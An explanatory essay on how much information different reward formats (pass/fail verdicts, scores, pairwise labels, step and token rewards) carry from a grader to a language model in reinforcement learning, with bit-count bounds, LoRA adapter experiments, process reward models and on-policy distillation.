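# How much information binary, continuous, pairwise and per-step rewards carry from a grader to the model it trains

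## How a grader's output becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward for the result, and changes to earn more reward later. Language models usually undergo it after pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers use it to improve a model at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and to bring its replies closer to what people want, which no program can check. The second use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the important tools for deploying recent machine learning systems.

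The model writes its own answer, with no worked answer to copy, and a grader turns that answer into a reward. The reward is the only information the model gets about the grader's criteria. It can be a pass or fail, a score such as 0.73, a preference between two answers, or a mark on every step. Researchers disagree about how much these formats differ in what a model can learn from them, and whether the difference matters in practice.

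### The training loop

Training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics question from a dataset. The policy, the standard name for the language model being trained, writes a complete answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This answer is called a rollout or an episode. A grader then assigns it a reward. The grader may be a reward model (a separate network trained to predict people's judgements), a language model acting as judge, or an automatic checker that compares the final result with a stored one. An optimizer uses the reward to adjust the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the adjusted policy answers the next batch of prompts. According to Lambert, a training run repeats this for thousands or even millions of batches.

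The most common algorithms for the update are policy-gradient methods, and they share one formula:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout, θ the weights, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy writes y in response to x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) has one entry per weight and gives the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The advantage A is a single number for how much better y did than the policy's average. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

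The formula follows from the aim of raising the average reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of π(y | x) · R(y), where R(y) is the reward. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) · R(y). Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this sum is the average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own rollouts, which can be estimated from a handful of samples. The derivation never differentiates R, and the update uses only the number the grader outputs, so the grader can be a person, a compiler or a closed commercial model.

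The algorithm computes the advantage by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to one and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero. The baseline reduces the random variation between updates, which Lambert describes as a common problem of the plain method.

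The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so if the whole rollout gets a single reward and nothing else assigns credit to individual tokens, every token gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Many set-ups also penalize the model for drifting too far from the starting model. The algorithm computes this penalty from the two models' probabilities, so it carries no information from the grader.

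Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, samples several rollouts for each prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the grader gives one reward per rollout, all tokens in the rollout share that advantage.

### Eight answers and four kinds of reward

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, A to H, to one question, and the grader scores them from 0.90 down to 0.15. The same grader could instead pass the top three and fail the rest, or pick the better of any two answers. The table shows the results of each format for the eight answers, with the plain group mean as the baseline.

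| Answer | Continuous score | Advantage from score | Binary verdict | Advantage from verdict | Comparisons won, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.40 | 1 | +0.625 | 7 |
| B | 0.80 | +0.30 | 1 | +0.625 | 6 |
| C | 0.70 | +0.20 | 1 | +0.625 | 5 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 4 |
| E | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.375 | 3 |
| F | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.375 | 2 |
| G | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.375 | 1 |
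| H | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 |

Answer D's score is exactly average, so it has no effect on the weights under continuous scores. But under binary verdicts it counts as a failure, and the update pushes it down as hard as H, the worst of the eight answers.

A pairwise label compares two rollouts, for example "C is better than D". Eight rollouts make 28 pairs. The label does not record the size of the difference, so the gap of 0.20 between C and D produces the same kind of label as the gap of 0.05 between E and F. The update needs a number for each rollout, so the labels must be converted, either by counting wins, as in the last column, or by training a reward model on many such labels and using its scores.

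A process reward scores each step of an answer. Suppose D has four steps. The first two are correct, the third contains a mistake, and the fourth builds on that mistake, so the grader marks them 1, 1, 0 and 0. A common rule credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, which gives 2, 1, 0 and 0. The update then raises the probability of the first step's tokens most strongly. Subtracting a positive baseline at every step makes the credit for the two faulty steps negative, so the same rollout also lowers the probability of their tokens. A per-token reward applies the same method to each token instead of each step.

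### Counting in bits

The vocabulary for comparing these formats comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which founded information theory. Its unit of information is the bit. A device with two stable positions, such as a switch, stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits because together they have 2^N possible states. If one of the eight answers is picked at random, identifying it takes three bits because there are 2^3 equally likely possibilities.

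Where the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before one learns it:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, with p as the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. For a verdict that passes 3 answers in 8 the sum is

H = −(3/8) · log₂(3/8) − (5/8) · log₂(5/8) = 0.531 + 0.424 ≈ 0.954 bits.

This is close to the maximum of 1 bit for two outcomes, and the entropy stays fairly close to that maximum when the pass rate is near one half. At 1 pass in 8 it drops to 0.544 bits. If all answers pass or all fail, it is zero, because a fully predictable verdict carries no information.

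Entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about something of interest from noise. Mutual information, however, measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In Shannon's own example, a source sends 1,000 equally likely binary digits a second over a line that corrupts one in a hundred. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second, although about 990 digits arrive correctly, because not knowing which digits are wrong leaves 81 bits of uncertainty a second. If the line corrupted half of the digits, about 500 a second would still be correct by chance, but the receiver would get no information.

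Channel capacity is the highest mutual information a channel allows over all input distributions. Without noise, it depends only on the number of distinct signals. A teletype with 32 symbols carries up to 5 bits per symbol, a pass/fail verdict up to 1 bit, and a score in hundredths from 0.00 to 1.00 up to 6.66 bits. Noise lowers the capacity, and an uneven mix of inputs keeps the information actually carried below it. A grader that reverses one verdict in a hundred at random has a capacity of 0.919 bits per verdict, which it reaches only when half of the answers deserve to pass. When 3 in 8 deserve to pass, its verdict carries 0.875 bits about the correct one.

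The debate relies heavily on the data processing inequality. If a signal Y depends on a source X, and someone computes Z from Y without any other access to X, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y did. Xie writes in *Lecture 4* of a Duke University course on information theory that "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways. It equals the information in Z plus whatever Y adds to it, and it also equals the information in Y plus whatever Z adds. Z adds nothing, because everything it carries about X came from Y. The information in Z therefore equals the information in Y minus whatever Y adds to Z, and that amount is never negative.

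If we pick one of the eight answers in the running example at random and tell a colleague only its score, the colleague receives 3 bits, because all the scores differ and the colleague can identify the answer. If we first round the score to a verdict, the colleague receives 0.954 bits, and no later processing of the verdict can recover the other 2.046 bits.

Processing can also be harmless, depending on what one wants to know. The number of heads in a series of tosses is enough to estimate a coin's bias, and as Xie notes, discarding the order of the tosses loses no information about it.

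### Information about the task and information about the grader

The same dependence affects every bit count for rewards. Mutual information relates two quantities. One is the reward, or the update computed from it. The other can be either of two things, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean.

The information in a reward could be about the task, meaning which final result is correct or which method leads to it, or about the grader, meaning its whole scoring rule, including its quirks. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, counts information about the grader. It treats the unknown reward function as the message and each rollout with its reward as a noisy channel, so the bits narrow down which of a set of possible reward functions is in use.

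Information about the task and information about the grader are nearly the same for an automatic checker, since its rule is little more than the stored result. With a language model as judge, they can differ greatly. Suppose answers E and F contain the same reasoning and the same wrong result, but E closes with a courteous sentence, and the judge adds 0.05 for courtesy, scoring E at 0.40 and F at 0.35. Training on these scores makes E a little more likely than F for no mathematical reason. The gap is therefore noise for anyone who wants the policy to learn mathematics, but quite a clean signal for anyone who wants to know how the judge scores. A pass/fail verdict fails both answers and doesn't record the difference.

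The last digit of a reward in hundredths can reflect the mathematics, a stable preference of the judge, or chance. If the judge gives E 0.40 on one reading and 0.37 on the next purely by chance, the difference carries no information about either the mathematics or the judge's stable preferences. The reward's entropy is the same whichever of the three produced the digit. Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". That is sensible when designing a telephone network, but someone training a model cares what the bits are about.

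### Where opinions divide

Thinking Machines argues that the grader influences a policy-gradient update only through the advantage, so each episode provides on the order of one bit of information, however long the rollout. Supervised learning, in which the model imitates given text, arguably gets information from every token.

Others accept that arithmetic for a single verdict but think the limit depends on how the grader is designed. A grader that marks every step or token sends more signals per rollout, and the ceiling rises with the number of signals. Thinking Machines also says that one bit per episode is not a fundamental property of reinforcement learning.

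The remaining view is that counting bits measures the wrong thing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out the puzzle behind this view, which is that training works even though the policy gets only one reward, often binary, at the end of a rollout that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. If so few bits are enough, perhaps what matters is how much of the signal bears on the task, and a longer message with more noise could even be worse.

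These positions lead to different answers to questions that can be examined separately. Do the decimals of a continuous score add much to a verdict once the grader's noise is removed? Do pairwise labels keep most of the information in the scores? How much of the information in either remains after GRPO rescales each group? The courteous sentence in answer E raises another question that matters for safety as well as efficiency, which is whether a richer reward also passes on more of the grader's hidden preferences, including ones its developers do not know about.

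## The view that a verdict's few bits limit what the model can learn

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw". He complained that the update uses one number from the end of a rollout to adjust every step, including the wrong turns, whereas a person who had solved the problem would review the solution to work out which parts had helped.

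A month earlier, Thinking Machines had published a proof of its one-bit limit that takes just a few lines.

### The bound for a single update

Let R be the grader's reward function, which is unknown at the start, and let h be the training history so far, including the current weights. The policy generates a rollout, and the optimizer computes the update G by multiplying S, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, by Adv, the advantage. The quantity of interest is I(G; R | h), the information that G gives about R to someone who already knows h.

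1. I(G; R | h) ≤ I((S, Adv); R | h). The optimizer computes G from S and Adv alone, so by the data processing inequality G cannot carry more information about R than S and Adv carry together.
2. I((S, Adv); R | h) = I(S; R | h) + I(Adv; R | S, h). The information in the pair is the information in S plus whatever Adv adds for someone who already knows S.
3. I(S; R | h) = 0. The policy samples the rollout from its own probabilities, which depend only on the current weights, and the grader has not yet seen the rollout. S therefore reveals nothing about R that the history did not.
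4. I(Adv; R | S, h) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B. No quantity carries more information than its own entropy, and the entropy of a quantity with B possible values is at most log₂ B.

With a pass/fail verdict and a fixed baseline, B is 2, so the limit is one bit. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the rollout.

With a group baseline, as in GRPO, the advantage of one rollout also depends on the rewards of the others, so it can take more than two values. But the algorithm computes all the advantages in a group of 32 rollouts from 32 binary verdicts, so together they still carry at most 32 bits.

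### Why the size of the gradient makes no difference

The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion entries but carries only one bit from the grader. The rollout and the current weights determine all of those entries before the grader gives its verdict. The verdict then selects between two possible updates, one that makes the rollout more likely and one that makes it less likely. The gradient also contains a great deal of information about how the policy already behaves, but none of that comes from the grader.

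Imagine two laboratories that hold identical copies of a model and run the same training code with the same random seed, so that both copies write the same rollouts. Only one laboratory has a grader. To keep the two copies identical, it has to send the other laboratory one bit per rollout and nothing else. For 320,000 rollouts, the messages would fit in a file of 40 kilobytes. (Rounding differences between real computers would spoil the exact match, but they have nothing to do with the grader.)

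### Adding up a training run

The proof assumes the history is known, so the limits for successive episodes add up. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with 32 rollouts per problem. At one bit per rollout, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits.

Thinking Machines compared this number with the capacity of a small low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in the first and rows in the second. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, while its rank-1 correction has only 8,192 trainable numbers. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 3 million parameters, more than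 nine times the number of bits in the MATH run.

Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which neural networks stored about two bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through much more reinforcement learning. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, which makes 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that training a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

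### Tests with small adapters

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a rank-1 adapter should do as well as full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Thinking Machines tested this on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with correctness of the final answer as the reward. It used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B rather than a Qwen model because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. It tried a range of learning rates (the size of each step) for each set-up and compared the best results. Rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, to within the noise in the results.

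A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger collection of mostly harder problems. The model improved at almost the same rate with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning. It also performed similarly across these methods on problems outside the training data, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both adapters and full fine-tuning, the model learned to backtrack and check its own work, and its reasoning grew longer.

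In supervised training on two datasets of worked answers, Thinking Machines found that adapters of low and medium rank fell behind full fine-tuning after some number of steps, and that lower ranks fell behind sooner. By the article's estimate, text supplies about one bit per token, so a long dataset can use up a small adapter's capacity. The contrast with the reinforcement learning results above, where small adapters kept up, is the best experimental support for the bit count.

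In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with pass/fail rewards. Full fine-tuning raised its average score from 40.5% to 44.9% and a rank-32 adapter raised it to 42.5%, but a rank-1 adapter left it at 40.5%. They conclude that learning to reason requires a minimum trainable capacity.

Storage space is an unlikely explanation. A rank-1 adapter for that model has roughly 700,000 parameters, enough for 1.4 million bits at two bits each, and the training updates used at most about a million verdicts. The learning rate is a more plausible cause. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout their main comparison, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate used for full fine-tuning. The differences are also small, and rank had no consistent effect. Rank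 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems. A rank-1 adapter reached 79.3% and full fine-tuning reached 77.3%. This is effectively a tie, because full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. On logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter reached 11.8% and full fine-tuning reached 19.1%, with a single run of each.

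In the DeepMath experiment, accuracy was 73.1% with a rank-64 adapter but fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Extra capacity cannot explain this collapse, so something must have gone wrong in the optimization. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate and schedule for all ranks, and they note that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which accuracy collapses. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate and saw no such collapse. An adapter can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the number of bits, so it is risky to infer from any one failure that the adapter lacked capacity.

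In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three kinds of reward: one verdict per rollout, a score for every step, and a reward for every token. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning with all three, although the runs with step scores later collapsed at every rank and under full fine-tuning. The adapter's success with single verdicts could therefore be misread as evidence that their few bits limit what the model can learn. Gernitis concludes that optimization dynamics, not the information in the reward, determine how large an adapter must be.

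A rank-1 adapter's success with a single verdict is weak evidence that the verdict carries little information if the adapter also works with a reward on every token. But the experiment was short, with 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has about a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits, so even one bit per token would barely have exceeded its capacity. A longer run with per-token rewards would be a better test.

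### Fewer bits when a problem has one right answer

One bit per rollout is a loose upper limit for mathematics problems, because rollouts that reach the same result get the same verdict, and only one result can be correct. Suppose that in the running example, answers A, B and C end in 12, D in 15, E and F in 20, G in 9, and H in 30. If the correct result is 12, A, B and C pass and the others fail. Each of the five distinct results gives one such pattern of verdicts, and a sixth pattern, in which all eight answers fail, occurs if the correct result is something else. Six patterns carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, whereas eight independent verdicts could carry 8 bits.

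In general, K rollouts with M distinct final results can produce at most M + 1 patterns of verdicts, so the group carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits about the correct result. Since M cannot exceed K, the group carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 rollouts, the limit is log₂ 33, or about 5 bits. The MATH run therefore supplied at most about 50,000 bits rather than 320,000.

| Training run | Problems × rollouts | Limit at one bit per rollout | Limit if each problem has one correct result |
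|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, MATH | 10,000 × 32 | 320,000 bits | about 50,000 bits |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 332,800 × 16 | 5.3 million bits | about 1.4 million bits |
| Gernitis, one verdict per rollout | 400 × 4 | 1,600 bits | about 930 bits |

The lower limit applies only if the only unknown is which final result is correct. The grader must pass every rollout with that result, fail every other rollout, and make no random errors. An automatic checker that compares numbers comes close to meeting these conditions, but a test suite for programs does not, because many different programs can be correct and the verdict on one may not determine the verdicts on the others. A language model that judges essays, or that deducts marks for clumsy reasoning, can give different verdicts to two rollouts with the same result. In such cases 32 rollouts could produce any of 2³² patterns of verdicts,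 and the limit returns to 32 bits.

The verdicts often carry far less information than even the lower limit allows. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely results is correct, and the policy's 32 rollouts each propose a different one. All 32 will probably fail, and together their verdicts carry only about 0.36 bits on average.

The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that so few bits must mean little learning. The rank-1 adapter in that experiment raised accuracy on 100 held-out problems from about 37.5% to 55%, with at most about 930 bits (116 bytes) of information about the correct results. Gernitis argues that the model already had the skill and needed only a small adjustment. Before training, the model found a correct answer within four attempts on 53.5% of the problems in a related test.

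The proof limits what the model learns about the reward function, not what it can work out by exploring. It therefore does not show that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the base model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that people often draw this conclusion from bit counts. The conclusion suits those who regard the bit count as a serious limit, since a small amount of information can select among abilities that a model has but can hardly create new ones.

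### Low pass rates

Most attempts at a hard task fail, so the verdicts are predictable and the model learns little from them. Supervised learning avoids this problem because it trains the model on the correct answer, even if the model gave that answer a very low probability.

In the simplest case, a question has N equally likely answers, so a guess is right with probability p = 1/N. Learning the correct answer gives −log₂ p bits, while the verdict on one guess gives the binary entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

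| Possible answers | Pass rate p | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from a verdict on one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 16.61 | 0.00018 |

The last row roughly describes an untrained language model guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the correct token would give the model about 92,000 times as much information as a verdict on its guess. The model would also need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of being right at least once, and in GRPO a group in which every guess is wrong produces no update.

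The low pass rates at which a verdict carries little information take up only a narrow strip at the left edge of an ordinary graph of bits against pass rate. Proponents of the argument prefer a logarithmic scale for the pass rate, because they assume that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation. On that scale, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 covers four fifths of the distance to 100% before it reaches 10%, and each verdict up to that point carries less than half a bit. The assumption is open to question, because the usual scaling laws for language models describe how prediction loss falls with computation and do not directly describe pass rates. Verdicts still carry very little information at low pass rates on either scale.

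Comparing the two formulas directly can also be misleading, because the binary entropy averages over success and failure, while −log₂ p is the information gained only when the answer to which the model gave probability p turns out to be correct. Above a pass rate of one half, the binary entropy is larger, which seems to mean that a verdict gives a competent model more information than the correct answer would. At p = 0.9, for example, the verdict gives 0.47 bits and the answer 0.15. A fair comparison averages the information from the answer over all the answers that might be correct.

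Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers. Learning the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average. If the model instead samples an answer according to these probabilities and receives a verdict on it, it gets an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 0.91 bits. The verdict can never provide more information than the correct answer, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the verdict on any guess. With only two possible answers, the amounts are equal, since a failed guess also reveals the correct answer. The correction removes the verdict's supposed advantage at high pass rates but does not change the problem at low ones.

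Verdicts also carry little information when a model that almost always succeeds is trained to be more reliable. At a 99% success rate, each verdict carries only 0.081 bits, yet many practical uses need an even higher success rate.

### Bits per token of computation

Long rollouts make the gap in information between one verdict and one correct answer much wider, because the model has to generate thousands of tokens before it receives the verdict. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the difference per token.

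In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token at every position. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token provides at most about 16 bits at the start. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of training as it learns to use the context.

The essay uses 10,000 tokens as a cautious estimate of the length of a reinforcement learning rollout on a hard reasoning problem. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version. One verdict per 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, the essay's guess is a million tokens, which lowers the limit to 0.000001 bits per token. Pretraining at 3 bits per token would then supply 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per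 token processed.

The essay checks its figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which it estimates at about a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Those numbers give 3 bits of storage per training token only if each parameter holds about 30 bits. At the two bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites, the result is 0.2 bits per token. This makes the check weaker than it looks, although even 0.2 bits is 2,000 times the per-token limit for a 10,000-token rollout.

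Reinforcement learning has succeeded in mathematics and programming despite this large gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests an explanation, which is that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of what a model learns but not its depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so progress on one test used to come with progress on many others. If this hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks its developers select, with less improvement elsewhere. The essay cites the game-playing systems of the AI company DeepMind as precedents, because they beat people at individual games but transferred little from one game to the next. The hypothesis is testable, but the bit count does not establish it, because a few bits could just as well select a habit that is useful everywhere, such as checking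 one's work.

### What the bound leaves open

Thinking Machines and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both describe these figures as ceilings. A model may learn much less from a verdict than the verdict contains, and the same is true of text in pretraining, so a higher ceiling does not guarantee more learning. How much the model learns also depends on its starting policy. If that policy never earns a reward, the entropy of the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, however many rollouts it generates.

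Some bits may also be more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. If pretraining provides a million times as many bits, its advantage in useful information could therefore be much smaller.

Thinking Machines also warns that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system learns to predict what it will observe as well as which actions earn rewards. A programming model that learned to predict a compiler's error messages could learn many bits from a single episode, even if the reward were only pass or fail.

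Even for policy gradients, the proof covers only rollouts with a single reward at the end. If every step or token gets its own reward, Adv becomes a list of numbers and the one-bit limit no longer holds.

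## The view that rewards on every step or token lift the limit

The proof of the one-bit limit uses the reward's format only in its last step, which bounds the entropy of the advantage by log₂ B. On this view, the limit therefore arises because the grader gives only one verdict per rollout.

### The bound for many marks

Suppose the grader returns T marks for a rollout, r₁ to r_T, and mark t can take A_t different values. Only the end of the proof changes:

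I(G; R | h) ≤ H(r₁, …, r_T | S, h) ≤ Σ H(r_t | S, h) ≤ Σ log₂ A_t

The second inequality holds because the joint uncertainty about several marks never exceeds the sum of their separate uncertainties. The two are equal only if the marks are independent. With pass/fail marks, every A_t is 2 and the limit is T bits. The marks on a 10,000-token rollout could then carry 10,000 bits, or about 33,000 if each mark had ten possible values.

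A guessing game reaches this limit. The grader holds a secret string of 20 binary digits, each chosen by a coin toss, and the policy guesses all 20. If the grader marks each digit right or wrong, one rollout reveals the whole string, because any digit marked wrong must have the other value. The table compares this with two coarser rewards for the same guess.

| Reward for one guess | Possible values | Bits about the secret string |
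|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole string | 2 | 0.00002 |
| Number of correct digits | 21 | about 3.2 |
| A mark on every digit | 1,048,576 | 20 |

A policy that never repeated a guess would need about half a million attempts on average to find the string if the grader judged only the whole string, but one attempt if it marked every digit.

The game is unusually favourable to dense rewards because its digits are independent, each guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a wrong guess reveals the right digit. Steps in a mathematical argument fit these conditions much less well.

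### Marks on reasoning steps

In the running example, the four steps of answer D got the marks 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the grader fails every step after a mistake, the position of the first mistake determines all the marks, so a four-step solution has five possible patterns, one for each position and one for a solution without mistakes. A solution with S steps has S + 1 possible patterns, so its marks carry at most log₂(S + 1) bits. The limit is 4 bits instead of 15 for 15 steps, and less than 10 bits for 1,000 steps.

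First-error marks improve most on a verdict when problems are hard and the pass rate is low. Suppose that the first mistake is equally likely to fall on each of 15 steps, and that a solution without mistakes always reaches the correct result. If the policy solves half of its problems, the marks carry 1 + ½ · log₂ 15 ≈ 2.95 bits, about three times as much as the verdict. If it solves one problem in a hundred, the verdict carries 0.081 bits and the marks carry 3.95, almost 50 times as much. A group of rollouts that all fail can also still produce an update if they go wrong at different steps.

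The grader could instead judge each step separately and pass a valid deduction from a false premise. All 2^S patterns of marks are then possible again, but most are unlikely because a competent model gets most steps right. If each of 15 steps has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the marks carry about 4.3 bits in total.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that even step scores carry too little information, because two quite different mistakes can receive the same number. They train a second model, the verifier, to comment on each step in words. When a solution fails, their method finds the first step that the verifier faults and has the policy try again from that step and from every earlier one, with the verifier's comments in its prompt. The weight update still uses only the final verdicts on the new attempts, so the comments affect it only by changing which solutions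 the policy tries.

### Where a process reward model gets its information

A process reward model is a network that scores the steps of a solution. The bound limits how much information its scores can carry, but whether they contain anything new about the task depends on how developers trained it. According to the related-work survey in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), early models learned from step labels by people or AI systems. Later ones either took step scores from the token probabilities of a model trained on final outcomes or learned to predict the chance of eventual success from a partial solution.

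Human step labels add information because a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and an outcome label then rewards the faulty steps too. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared three ways of training a reward model on the same solutions: step labels from a large process reward model, outcome labels from that same model, and a check of the final answer. It measured how often each reward model picked a correct solution out of 500. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also did better than the answer check, whose main weakness was that it accepted correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. This is good evidence that step labels train a better reward model, but the experiment used the scores to select among finished solutions, not to train a policy.

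Step labels can instead be derived from final outcomes. A common method cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times, and uses the share of correct results as the value of that step. With 15 steps and 8 continuations each, the checker gives 120 verdicts for one solution. By the data processing inequality, a network trained on these values cannot learn more about the answer key from them than the verdicts contained. If the problem has one correct result, anyone who knows it can compute all the step values by running the model, without consulting the checker, so the values contain no information about the task beyond that result. They do show where the model tends to go wrong, which takes a lot of computation to find out.

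(The network usually starts as a pretrained language model and may use what it already knows about mathematics. This knowledge can be new to the policy if the network is larger or has read different text, but it doesn't come from the outcome labels.)

Redistributing old information can be useful in itself, because the trained network can score new rollouts immediately and assign credit to particular steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the form of these scores matters. They compare two candidates, both defined by how a reference policy would finish the solution. One is the expected final reward after a step, and the other is the step's advantage, which is the change in that expectation caused by the step.

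Suppose a problem has a safe route that always earns 0.6 and a hard route that ends in a choice of five options. One option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The reference policy takes each route half the time and picks among the five options at random, so its expected reward is 0.4 at the start, 0.6 on the safe route and 0.2 on the hard one. The table shows the marks for a policy that takes the safe route and for one that takes the hard route and picks the option worth 1.

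| Route and type of mark | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard route, expected reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Safe route, expected reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Hard route, advantage | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safe route, advantage | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

Marks based on expected reward favour the safe route, although the hard one earns more, because they count the same promising position again at every step. The advantages add up to the final reward minus 0.4, so they rank the routes correctly. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any reference policy as step rewards preserves the best policy, while using expected rewards can lead to a much worse one. An ordinary policy-gradient update with a baseline of 0.4 would assign the whole rollout the same total as the advantages do, so here the process reward only divides the outcome among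 the steps.

### A teacher's probability for every token

On-policy distillation goes further and rewards every token. It needs no process reward model, because the grader is an existing language model, the teacher. The policy in training is the student. Kevin Lu describes the method in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025:

1. The student writes a rollout, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
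2. The teacher processes the rollout and computes the probability it would have given to each token after the same preceding text. This takes a single pass and no writing by the teacher.
3. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The optimizer uses this reward as the token's advantage.

Suppose the student is about to calculate either an area or a perimeter, and gives the word "area" a probability of 0.8 and "perimeter" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.08 if the student writes "area" and ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ +1.50 if it writes "perimeter". The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.36. Its negative, 1.36, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when the two agree. "Reverse"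 means that the average is taken over what the student writes rather than what the teacher would write.

Each token gets credit only for its own reward, not for later ones, so the discount factor is zero. Larger discount factors did not improve the results. Many training programs already include the reward calculation, because the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model compares the same two probabilities, with the starting model in the teacher's place. Replacing the starting model with a teacher turns a term that carried no information from the grader into the whole reward.

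Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the result with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but a small student model treated the question as arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading phrases received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. A pass-or-fail grade on the final answer would have penalized it without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

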